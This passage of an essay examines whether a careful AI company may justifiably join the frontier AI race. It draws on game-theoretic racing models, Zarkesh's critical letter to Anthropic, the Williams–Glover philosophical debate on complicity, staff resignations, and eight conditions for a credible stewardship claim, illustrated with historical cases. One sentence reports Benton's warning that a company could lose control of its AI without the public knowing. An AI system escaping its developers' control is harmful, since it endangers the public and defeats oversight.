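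Racing can also weaken the standard-setting effect. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, companies respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain in most of the cases tested. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same share used for safety and a common limit on speed, the risk would be about 4 percent.

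### Whether rivals would slow down too

Suppose one of the three companies cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the level that would be best for all three together. Its rivals then cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. In this model, a careful firm that wants to reduce the risk does much better by slowing down than by keeping up with its rivals.

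Other models differ on how rivals respond. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down if one company can convincingly commit to caution, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Without such a commitment, companies may race even when they expect powerful AI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the conditions that produce this behaviour the "suicide region". A company that races can therefore still be sincere in its warnings about AI.

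*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies that care only about profit would hold back without government help. In the model, safety advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high, they can restrain each other, and a permanent race is no longer stable. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

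Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger. The difference comes mainly from what companies can do with the information. Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once, so a team that learns its rival is close behind can only take a bigger gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's companies watch each other over time, and breaking away is less attractive because rivals can respond. Real AI companies can also respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer model is probably the better guide on this point.

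### Zarkesh's letter

If the outcome depends on what companies expect of one another, a company's habit of distrusting its rivals can be dangerous. Shaya Zarkesh makes this criticism of Anthropic in a letter to his former colleagues there. He joined the company in October 2024 and came to lead a research infrastructure team. He left about three months before publishing the letter, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better off.

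In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) accepts that Anthropic's founders made the stewardship claim sincerely. He argues that people who believe Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have a strong altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety that protect its position. He was disturbed by how strong a case the company needed before it would risk falling behind.

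He thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether it should do capabilities research. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually, he writes, it came to see pushing progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as desirable. He counts Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause as another concession to competition.

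Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has accelerated the race in three ways. It has advanced the frontier itself. It has helped Chinese companies, which have trained their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models (distillation). And it has pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He also says that Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish views" of its competitors and of China have made cooperation harder.

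Zarkesh argues that Anthropic has an incentive to keep distrusting OpenAI. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it can't trust others to lead, so if it came to think better of OpenAI, it would lose much of its safety argument for going fast. He says the same pressure acts on individuals. People who joined Anthropic to do good find it very painful to consider that their work may have done harm, and trusting a competitor makes that possibility harder to avoid. Zarkesh did not appreciate how far his own reasoning was motivated until he had left. He now calls his earlier attitude to Sam Altman "far too cynical", according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

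This matters most when companies try to agree on how to slow down. Any agreement will suit some companies better than others. Even with outside evaluators, companies will have to trust one another over unclear cases. OpenAI recently published figures on how well its models predict text, which Zarkesh calls "a true olive branch", although he grants that a limit based on such figures might favour OpenAI. He worries that Anthropic will always be able to find a reasonable objection to a proposal that would make it lose its lead, and that even Anthropic may be unable to tell whether the objection is really about safety.

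He also doubts that the race to the top can work between companies on bad terms, since it is hard to lead people by example after alienating them. His point is strongest for practices that depend on goodwill. But a rival that dislikes Anthropic can still copy a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, and may do so if it is losing recruits to Anthropic.

### The case for leading anyway

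*Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter. But Zarkesh himself partly defends the company. He credits it with setting important precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable research on making AI behave as intended, and working with politicians on regulation. He also praises its voluntary sacrifices in admitting embedded evaluators, delaying the initial training of its next frontier model and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. He doesn't ask it to close. He thinks it could still do a great deal of good, and that it doesn't need a low opinion of its competitors to justify its existence.

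In his essay of the same month, Amodei replies more generally that a company can best set an example when it is in the lead, even though leading also speeds up the field. He says that Anthropic has tried for six years to balance the two effects and has made many mistakes, but that its record supports the strategy. He writes that at many points it gave up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also proposes laws that would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. That proposal is hard to reconcile with simply wanting to get there first, though a leader can also accept a limit that binds everyone more easily than one that lets others catch up.

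Amodei shows that a lead has benefits as well as costs, but not that the benefits are larger. In the illustrative sum, he would have to show that Anthropic's example keeps its rivals' risk below 37.5 percent, or below 35 percent if haste has affected Anthropic too. Neither he nor Zarkesh estimates how much Anthropic has accelerated its rivals. Zarkesh describes three plausible kinds of acceleration but gives no dates or amounts. He also arrived more than three years after Anthropic's founding, so he did not see the beginning of the shift he describes. METR has estimated how much progress has sped up inside Anthropic, but that estimate does not measure Anthropic's effect on OpenAI or Google.

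Zarkesh's argument about distrust also has a limit, because Anthropic's motive for thinking badly of OpenAI doesn't make its opinion wrong. OpenAI has a similar motive for thinking badly of Anthropic. These motives are a reason to give little weight to either company's opinion of the other and to rely on outsiders who have nothing to gain. One test of Zarkesh's charge is whether Anthropic accepts a pacing rule that outside experts consider sound and that allows OpenAI or Google to overtake it. If it does, he will have been too pessimistic about his former employer.

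## Whether being the more careful firm makes it right to take part

Suppose a careful firm's factual claims are all true: its rivals would carry on without it, it is safer than they are, and its presence lowers the total risk even after allowing for haste. Under premise 7, the firm may then take part. Philosophers have argued about a similar case since 1973, when Bernard Williams invented a chemist called George for *Utilitarianism for and against*, written with J. J. C. Smart.

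### George the chemist

George has a new doctorate, poor health and no job. His wife works to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and says he cannot accept. The older chemist answers that the laboratory will stay open if George refuses, and that the job will go to a rival with no scruples, who would probably push the research along faster. He wants George to take the job partly because this rival alarms him.

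The older chemist relies on premises 1 and 2. Consequentialists, who judge an act only by its results, should agree with him, since George's family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams expects utilitarians, the consequentialists who measure results by people's happiness, to find this answer obviously right.

Williams thinks consequentialists leave out the idea that people have a special responsibility for their own actions, which they don't have for the actions of others. For a consequentialist, George is as responsible for the weapons he fails to prevent as for the ones he makes, a view Williams calls negative responsibility. Williams objects that this attacks George's integrity, not that George would feel bad in the job. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is, and a theory that tells him to set it aside whenever someone keener would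 otherwise take the job lets other people's plans decide what he does with his life.

In Williams's other example, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other one. Williams writes that if Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying, "like most who use that phrase".

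The integrity objection doesn't fit a company well, because a company founded to build AI has no long-held opposition to building it, although some of its staff may. But Williams's point about other people's plans applies well. A firm that builds something dangerous because its rivals would build it anyway has let the least scrupulous of them decide what it does. Their plans may give the firm a reason to build, but it can still choose not to.

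George also has an advantage over a leading company. The older chemist wants him because he would do the work more slowly than his rival. A company can't lead an industry by working more slowly than its competitors. It has to do at least as much of the dangerous work as they do and hope to do it more safely.

### Glover's reply

The philosopher Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), starts with the case of a scientist much like George. He points out that "someone else will do it" would excuse almost anything, since somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or torturer. Yet he thinks the excuse is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts mainly by their results, as he does. He therefore looks for results that people who use the excuse overlook.

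The scientist might do something more useful elsewhere, while the person who would replace him probably would not. Refusing on principle may slightly discredit weapons research among his colleagues, and it lets him campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and works as slowly as he can without losing it, he commits himself to years of deceit, which may spread to the rest of his life. Glover thinks such side effects usually count strongly against taking the job, though an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to accept.

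Glover adds that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, while most people's refusals go unnoticed. This is awkward for a leading AI company that hopes to set standards by taking part, because that depends on other companies and governments watching what it does. If they watch closely enough to copy its safeguards, they would also notice if it stopped building. They might still be less willing to follow, because withdrawing is much harder than copying a filter. But a company that expects its example to influence others when it takes part can't simply assume that its refusal would have no effect.

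Glover is less sympathetic to integrity. He calls the view he opposes the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that an honest person should take no part in lies, even if lies come to rule the world. Glover objects that people who follow this principle keep their own hands clean while others suffer for it. If Jim simply couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would think an admirable trait had too much influence over him. If Jim explained that he was preserving his integrity, even though nineteen more people would die, Glover would think him too attached to his own virtue. The principle also assumes that doing harm is worse than knowingly letting the same harm happen, which Glover doubts.

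On Glover's view, a careful firm may take part if the results, including the side effects, are better than if it stayed out. His reply to Williams is strongest when people know what will happen if they refuse, as Jim does in Williams's example, but an AI company can only estimate this.

### Contributing to a wrong or doing it

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has done humanitarian work, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer another way to judge people who take part reluctantly. *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) distinguishes people who carry out a wrong, alone or together, from people who knowingly contribute to a wrong that others carry out. Contributors are complicit, and how badly they act depends on how serious the wrong is, how much their contribution matters to it, and how far they share the wrongdoers' purpose. Complicity always counts against an act, but other reasons can outweigh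 it. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, for example, aid agencies fed refugees in camps that the killers controlled, and some of the food went to the killers.

Talisman's part in Sudan fits this description, because the government did the bombing and the oil company helped to pay for it. An engineer at an AI company, or a firm that rents computers to one, may also be a contributor. But a company that leads the industry trains and releases its own models. If one of them causes a catastrophe, the company has done more than contribute to someone else's action. It is a contributor to the danger from its rivals' models, which it may increase by making those rivals hurry.

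A company might answer that its effect on its rivals' speed is too small to matter. Glover addresses this kind of argument with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of a hundred bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, each company that speeds up the race a little is responsible for a share of the whole increase.

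AI companies can fairly object to being compared with bandits or with George's laboratory. Bandits mean to take the food, and a weapons laboratory means to make weapons. AI companies hope to produce medicines and other benefits, and the catastrophe they risk would be a side effect they are trying to avoid. Whether they do wrong at all therefore depends on when it is acceptable to put other people at risk.

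### The people put at risk

In the earlier illustration, a careful firm's presence cut the risk of catastrophe from 30 percent to 25. Five of those 25 percentage points come from the firm's own AI. The people who bear that risk never agreed to it, and they can object that the firm has still imposed a risk on them, even if the overall risk is lower.

Consent can make very large risks acceptable. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in ten, because the patient has agreed to it and hopes to benefit. But even the best surgeon can't operate on a patient who refuses, and the fact that a worse surgeon might operate instead is no defence. Doctors do treat unconscious patients without asking, but only for those patients' own good and until they wake up. That exception doesn't cover AI companies, because the public is able to answer and the companies have had years to ask.

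Suppose several people are racing cars through a town at 90 miles an hour. Another driver joins them at 70 because he believes somebody wilder would otherwise take his place. He may be right that pedestrians are safer with him in the race. Yet if he runs one over, he can't excuse himself by saying his replacement would have been going faster. He might hope to get in front and slow everyone down, as a safety car does on a racetrack. But a safety car works because the rules forbid the other drivers to overtake it, and no such rule applies in the street.

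A humane prison guard is a better model for the careful firm. Suppose an unjust prison needs a new guard and the other applicant beats prisoners. The prisoners never agreed to be there, but they would much rather have the humane guard, and most people would think he did nothing wrong by taking the job. Jim's captives are in the same position. Each faces certain death if Jim refuses and a one-in-twenty chance of it if he accepts and picks at random. In Williams's story they beg him to accept, which is consent to the better of the two outcomes but not to their captivity.

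The prisoners' preference for the jailer over a crueller guard justifies what he does only if he can't let them out and doesn't use his position to get a bigger prison built. AI companies can't shut down their rivals, but governments could restrain all of them, and a careful firm can help or hinder that.

Requiring consent from every person at risk would be too strict. Airliners and power stations endanger people who never consented, and societies deal with this through laws that set limits, require licences and make someone pay for accidents. An American nuclear operator, for instance, needs a federal licence and shares the cost of a large accident at any other operator's plant. A reasonable version of the objection is that a firm needs public authorisation of this kind. This objection is stronger for AI, because regulators who license power stations would never accept a 15 percent chance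 of catastrophe.

### The lesser evil and its limits

The careful firm's powerful reply is that if its presence really cuts the risk from 30 percent to 25, everyone is safer, including the people who object. Unlike in many lesser-evil cases, nobody is sacrificed to save others, because a catastrophe that would kill everyone threatens everyone equally. Someone who preferred the 30 percent risk would care more about who imposes it than about their own survival.

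This reply works only if the firm must choose between taking part and leaving the field to its rivals. Williams admits that philosophers' examples tend to limit the alternatives arbitrarily. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a company could instead spend its whole budget on safety research and global coordination until the money ran out. If that cut the risk to 22 percent, taking part would no longer be the lesser evil. The post argues that many kinds of safety research don't need frontier models, which contradicts Anthropic's 2023 case for building them. Investors would probably object, and the company would have little influence left once the money was gone.

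Williams also admits that such examples leave out how people got into their situation. Jim wandered into the square by accident. An AI company that helped to start the race has a weaker claim to be choosing the lesser evil. Talisman's claim was weaker in the same way once its own work had made Sudan's oilfields productive. The AI company may still do best by carrying on, but it bears some blame for having only bad choices.

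Uncertainty is a more serious problem. Jim can see the soldiers, but the careful firm has to estimate the risk both with and without itself, and it profits if it concludes that it should take part. If the risk without the firm were really 24 percent, its presence would make everyone less safe, and nobody can estimate such risks to within one percentage point, or even five. Zarkesh admits that his own reasoning at Anthropic was motivated. A firm that relies on the lesser-evil argument therefore has reason to want someone else to check its estimates.

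### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith, one of the main writers of Claude's constitution, works at Anthropic but accepts much of the case against AI companies. In November 2025, when he was leaving Open Philanthropy to join Anthropic, he wrote that AI had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic might play an important part in this. He thought no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. In his view, nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and its medical and economic benefits did not currently justify the danger. He thought the only viable justification for trying to build it was that somebody else might.

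He joined partly because he thought he could help shape Claude's character, which he considered important work that suited his background. He also judged that Anthropic probably did more good than harm. It could study frontier models, publish evidence of danger and argue for regulation, and he thought this outweighed its contribution to the AI race. When he imagined the AI industry without Anthropic, it looked worse to him, though he conceded that this thought experiment could mislead because one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. But his decision didn't depend on the answer, since he thought a person could rightly do good work even inside an organisation that did more harm than good.

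Carlsmith considers the objection that Anthropic should do what it would want every company to do, which is to stop. He answers that some competitors would continue regardless, so Anthropic's stopping would not make them stop. Glover makes a similar point against asking "what if everyone did that?" A country that disarmed because it would be good if all countries did so might be destroyed by one that kept its weapons.

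He can consistently hold that the law should forbid every company to build superintelligence and that one company need not stop alone while the law allows the rest to continue. He also contributes to Anthropic rather than heading it, so he can justify his own job without justifying everything the company does. His argument is weakest where it relies on rivals who would never cooperate. It supports carrying on while such rivals exist, but it is a poor reason to race against companies that might agree to slow down.

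Carlsmith thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would. The company has since removed its pledge to halt development if it can't control the risks (The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026).

### Coxon, Benton and Bengio

Jacob Coxon drew the opposite conclusion from similar beliefs. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years working on the early training of AI models there and at OpenAI. Mills reports that Coxon gave up his equity to leave. In his resignation thread, Coxon attributed a stewardship claim to his colleagues: "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He did not dispute their view of their rivals, but he called the plan a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (a workplace messaging program).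 He thought anyone taking it would need extraordinary confidence that there was no better course, and he was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down.

Two senior researchers who stayed agreed with Coxon about the danger. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Their disagreement with Coxon was therefore about what the danger allowed them to do.

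Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes his former colleagues' choice in almost the same terms as George's. If their companies stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they risk taking part in enormous harm. Benton was moving to METR to assess AI companies from outside, which is the kind of third option Glover recommends looking for. He warned that a company could lose control of its AI without the public knowing. This strengthens the objection about consent, because people can't accept or refuse a risk they don't know about.

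*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* is an open letter by Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped make modern AI possible. He grants that staff have "real reasons to continue", above all their access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, and he rejects each American company's claim that it alone would use the technology morally. He says he ignored warnings about his own research for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and he suspects others of doing the same.

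Bengio's letter leaves open what happens after safety-minded staff leave. If less worried people replace them, the companies may become more dangerous, which is the older chemist's argument. Leaving makes more sense for people who can do as much good elsewhere. Bengio is recruiting as well as advising, since he offers them a place at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He also writes that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. Taken literally, that rules out the lesser-evil argument, but it would also require LawZero to show that its own AI carries no such risk.

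### Who has the authority to decide

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a writer who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, responds to Amodei's call to slow AI down. He is willing to call Amodei the "less-bad-AI-guy" and believes that his concern is genuine, but he argues that neither Amodei nor his peers should set the pace. This objection would remain even if everyone agreed on which company was the most careful, because being careful doesn't give someone the right to decide how fast AI should advance.

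Karpf supports this by arguing that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He somewhat overstates his case in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei also proposes laws. Karpf's own remedy is liability. In *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?*, the newsletter accompanying the article, he argues that companies would soon slow down if the government strictly punished them when their products hacked websites.

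His argument doesn't depend on believing that AI might kill everyone. He had described the insiders who fear this as sincere ideologues whom outsiders need not believe, a week earlier in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*. If he is right about them, the case for letting them decide how much risk everyone takes is even weaker.

Karpf's difficulty is that he doesn't trust the present American government to regulate AI either. He would rather slow the industry by opposing new data centres, to give a later government time to rebuild its ability to regulate. Until then, the companies will keep making the decisions. A careful firm could reasonably say that it has to act as well as it can until a competent regulator exists. But that is the lesser-evil argument again, and it doesn't give the firm authority over the people it puts at risk.

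Some AI workers seem to accept Karpf's distinction. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. They wrote that companies and countries face strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Bengio notes that the United States proposed putting atomic weapons under international control in 1946, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would be the first to leave the arms race.

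## What would make a stewardship claim credible

The public can't see most of the internal facts that determine whether a firm is careful. The firm can say that it is careful, but a careless firm gains just as much from being believed. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) predicts that AI companies with better safety reputations will find it easier to attract staff and customers. A company gets those benefits whether or not it deserves its reputation. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, concludes that statements of ethical commitment can't show ethical intent unless they reliably accompany ethical behaviour.

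In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues complained that outsiders often could not tell whether AI companies followed their early ethics principles. They asked companies to make verifiable claims instead, meaning statements that evidence could show to be false. People trust aeroplanes, they wrote, because of the laws, norms and institutions behind airline safety rather than a manufacturer's publicity. Several of the group worked at OpenAI at the time, including Amanda Askell, who later became one of the main writers of Claude's constitution.

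### Sacrifices that a careless firm would not make

The economist Michael Spence studied a similar problem in hiring, where employers can't see how productive an applicant will be. In an example from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants would have to spend 1.5 to earn 1 more, so only the more productive ones, who would spend 0.75, get the education. The employer can then tell them apart, even though education in this example makes nobody better at the job.

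Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would work, because everybody would study if it were below 1 and nobody would if it were above 2. Spence stresses that a signal can't distinguish people unless it is less burdensome for those who have the quality in question, so a burden that is equal for everyone doesn't show who has it, however large it is.

A costly signal is an act that shows good intentions because a firm without them would find it too expensive to copy. Suppose a firm can delay a dangerous product for safety testing. The delay costs a careful firm 2, because it had planned to do much of the testing anyway, and costs a careless firm 6. If being believed is worth 4 to either firm, the careful firm gains 2 by delaying and the careless firm would lose 2, so only the careful firm delays. If being believed is worth 8, the careful firm gains 6 and the careless firm gains 2, so both delay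 and outsiders can't use the delay to tell which firm is careful.

The careful firm can distinguish itself again by delaying for longer. If it waits three times as long and the costs rise in proportion, the delay costs it 6 and would cost the careless firm 18, so only the careful firm would accept the delay for a reward of 8. A sacrifice that was good evidence when an industry was small may therefore no longer be good evidence once trust brings in billions.

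Patell and Guest (2026) find an extreme form of the same difficulty in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where they examine how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If breaking a promise later would bring large enough gains, an aggressive country may find it worthwhile to imitate a peaceful one until it has the power it wants. They add that a country's intentions can change with its leaders, so even an honest signal may stop being accurate.

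In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorted costly signals about AI into four kinds:

- tying hands, or making public promises that are embarrassing to break;
- sunk costs, which a company pays at the start, for example by building test facilities;
- installment costs, which it will have to pay in the future, for example to keep verifying its systems;
- reducible costs, which it pays at the start but can earn back, for example by making its models easier to interpret.

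Safety spending that a firm can earn back, known as a reducible cost, seems to be the weakest evidence of restraint, because a careless firm would also pay for it. Training models on people's ratings is one example. Installment costs, which a firm pays over time, are better evidence in one respect, because outsiders can see whether the firm is still paying.

### Promises that are hard to break

Unlike a signal, which shows what a firm is like, a commitment changes what the firm will do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or brings a large loss. The classic account is the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagines a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The man makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit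 $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in all, so he can truthfully tell the seller that he won't pay it.

The bet is weak because the seller can pay the other party to cancel it. A company's promise is weak in the same way if the people who could enforce it would also gain by releasing the company from it, as investors might.

Schelling also explains that the law treats being able to be sued as a privilege of corporations because a company that can't be sued can't make a promise that others will rely on. A commenter on the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* applies this to AI companies and advises readers to treat a commitment as a statement of present intentions unless they can see how someone could sue or fine the company for breaking it. The commenter adds that weaker statements still have some value, which seems right, since breaking them does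 some harm to a company's reputation.

### Eight conditions

A stewardship claim would deserve belief if the firm met these conditions:

1. It has a measured safety advantage over named rivals.
2. It has fixed in advance when it will stop.
3. Someone outside the firm judges whether that point has come.
4. It has already borne real costs for the sake of safety.
5. Outsiders inspect it and are free to publish what they find.
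6. It supports laws that would bind it.
7. Rivals have copied its safety practices.
8. Its owners can't override its restraint.

The best evidence of a safety advantage is a test that outsiders apply in the same way to the firm and the rivals likely to replace it. The test has to measure the serious danger, such as overdue repairs in a refinery or how easily attackers get past a model's safeguards. A firm can fake an advantage by choosing its own measure, as BP did with injury rates and the cigarette makers did with tar readings. It can also compare itself with the worst company in the industry when a better one would take its place.

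A good stopping rule is a dated public document that specifies a level of danger, how to measure it and which activity will stop. Schelling advises leaving as little room as possible for judgement, because when the time comes everyone involved may prefer to avoid the painful step. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not fixed what each country would otherwise have received, so nobody could have checked whether it had rewarded or punished anyone. A firm can fake a stopping rule in the same way, with a vague trigger or no baseline. It can also set the trigger so high that stopping would come too late, or rewrite the rule when it gets close to the trigger.

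Schelling's advice on threats suggests another improvement. A threat to take one drastic step is harder to believe than a threat to take a series of small ones. If a firm promises to slow down a little at each warning sign, the public can see early whether it keeps its word.

The outside judge should have access to the evidence, the power to make a binding decision, and protection from dismissal by the firm. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that AI companies write their own voluntary commitments, choose the criteria and revise them alone. A judge can also be independent in name only. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how America's aviation regulator let Boeing employees act on the regulator's behalf, until Boeing was certifying 96 percent of the parts of its 737 MAX. In internal surveys, 39 percent of those employees reported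 undue pressure from management. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Costs support a stewardship claim if the firm chose to bear them and a careless firm would not have. Delays, lost sales and abandoned products can qualify. Firms can fake this evidence by taking credit for spending the law required, or by saying they held a product back for safety when it wasn't ready. Real cases can be hard to judge. In April 2026 Anthropic decided its Claude Mythos Preview model was too capable at cyberattacks for general release and gave it only to selected partners, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. To judge how strongly this supports a stewardship claim, one would need to know what the decision cost Anthropic and whether fear of lawsuits would have led a careless company to do the same.

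In their 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see confidential material, interview staff and choose their own tests. They would let a company keep secrets out of the public version of a report, but the auditors must be able to publish their conclusion even if the company dislikes it. The usual way to corrupt inspection is through money. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Inspection can also turn into box-ticking, and audits have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud.

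Support for regulation is convincing when a firm backs a specific bill that would cost it more than it would cost its rivals. A firm can fake such support by praising regulation in general while lobbying against each bill, or by backing a law that mainly burdens smaller competitors. In June 2026, Amodei proposed that governments should be able to block dangerous AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Critics can easily make this accusation against any leading firm that supports a law, and working out who would bear the law's costs helps test whether it is fair.

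To show that rivals have copied it, a firm needs dates showing that it acted first, evidence that the rivals' products became less dangerous, and preferably records of why the rivals acted. The easiest way to fake this influence is to claim credit for a change that regulators forced on everyone. A practice is also unlikely to spread unless rivals can afford it. Rosenstock warns that firms can send some signals without changing their behaviour much, while more demanding signals may keep a firm from competing successfully.

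Finally, somebody without a financial stake must be able to enforce the firm's restraint against its owners. This power can come from a law or from a charter that shareholders can't amend. Schelling mentions trucks with a sign saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock. The sign protects the driver because it shows that threatening him is pointless. A safety board that can refuse investors' demands protects managers in a similar way, but it can't reliably enforce restraint if the owners can replace it whenever it gets in their way.

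### Which conditions are necessary

Five of the conditions seem necessary. Without a measured advantage, the public has no reason to prefer the firm to its rivals. The firm needs a stopping rule because, even if it is careful today, it may face a much harder choice later. It needs an outside judge and independent inspection because it profits from a favourable answer. It also needs limits on its owners, who could otherwise cancel the other safeguards whenever they wanted. A strict law could replace the firm's own stopping rule, judge and limits on its owners.

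A stewardship claim is more credible if the firm has made sacrifices to act responsibly, supported laws to regulate its industry, and seen rivals copy its practices. A careful new firm may not yet have had to sacrifice anything, though, and an old sacrifice is weak evidence about new managers. Support for a law is partly just talk, but opposing a sound law is strong evidence against a firm that says it can't hold back alone. Copying by rivals is essential only if the firm's case depends on raising their standards.

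These eight conditions are requirements for believing a firm's claim, and a firm could be careful without meeting them. Meeting all eight would not prove that the firm makes the world safer. The conditions don't measure how much the firm accelerates the industry or determine whether it is right to take part in it.

### Five historical cases

In this table, "partly" means the evidence is weak or mixed. The BP column covers both the company's safety record and its later pledge to produce less oil. The nuclear operators appear as a group because they all belong to INPO.

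| Condition | BP | US nuclear operators | DuPont, 1975 | DuPont, 1988 | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured advantage | No: far more refinery violations than rivals | Partly: NRC grades are public, INPO's are secret | No: CFCs harm ozone whoever makes them | No: same reason | Partly: more smoke-free revenue than its main rival, but slower fall in cigarettes |
| Stopping rule | No: an output target, with no danger level | Partly: legal rules, but NRC let one plant delay an inspection | Partly: a promise with no threshold | Yes: an end date for production | No: "aspirational" targets |
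| Outside judge | No: BP dropped its own pledge | Yes: NRC can close plants | No: DuPont judged itself | Partly: the treaty required about half the cut | No: PMI set its own targets |
| Costs borne | Partly: modest spending on emissions | Yes: some closed plants to fix faults | Partly: research funding | Partly: gave up 2 percent of revenue | Partly: large investments, now profitable |
| Free inspection | Partly: published inquiries, after disasters | Partly: NRC publishes, INPO doesn't | Partly: scientists could study ozone, not DuPont's plans | Partly: same reason | Partly: FDA review and financial reports |
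| Support for binding laws | Partly: early support for climate policy | Partly: under federal licences, but found filters too expensive | No: asked for delay | Yes: backed worldwide limits | No: opposed effective tobacco control |
| Copied by rivals | Partly: Shell took a similar line on climate | Yes: through INPO, and abroad through WANO | No: no sign of it | Partly: Hoechst followed, under similar pressure | Unclear: its main rival also sells alternatives |
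| Owners can't override | No: new managers reversed the pledge | Yes: owners can't reopen a plant the NRC has closed | No: nothing bound them | Partly: only the treaty's cuts were binding | No: nothing binds them |

The nuclear operators score highest, but mostly because of legal requirements. DuPont's score improved between 1975 and 1988 partly for the same reason, since a treaty had begun to achieve what DuPont's promise could not. BP and PMI relied most on goals they had set themselves.

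The table can only illustrate the conditions, not test them, because they come partly from these same cases. A low score also doesn't prove that a firm will break its promise. DuPont met almost none of the conditions in 1975 and still kept its promise in the end, though the public had little reason to rely on that promise at the time.

### Could any firm meet them and survive?

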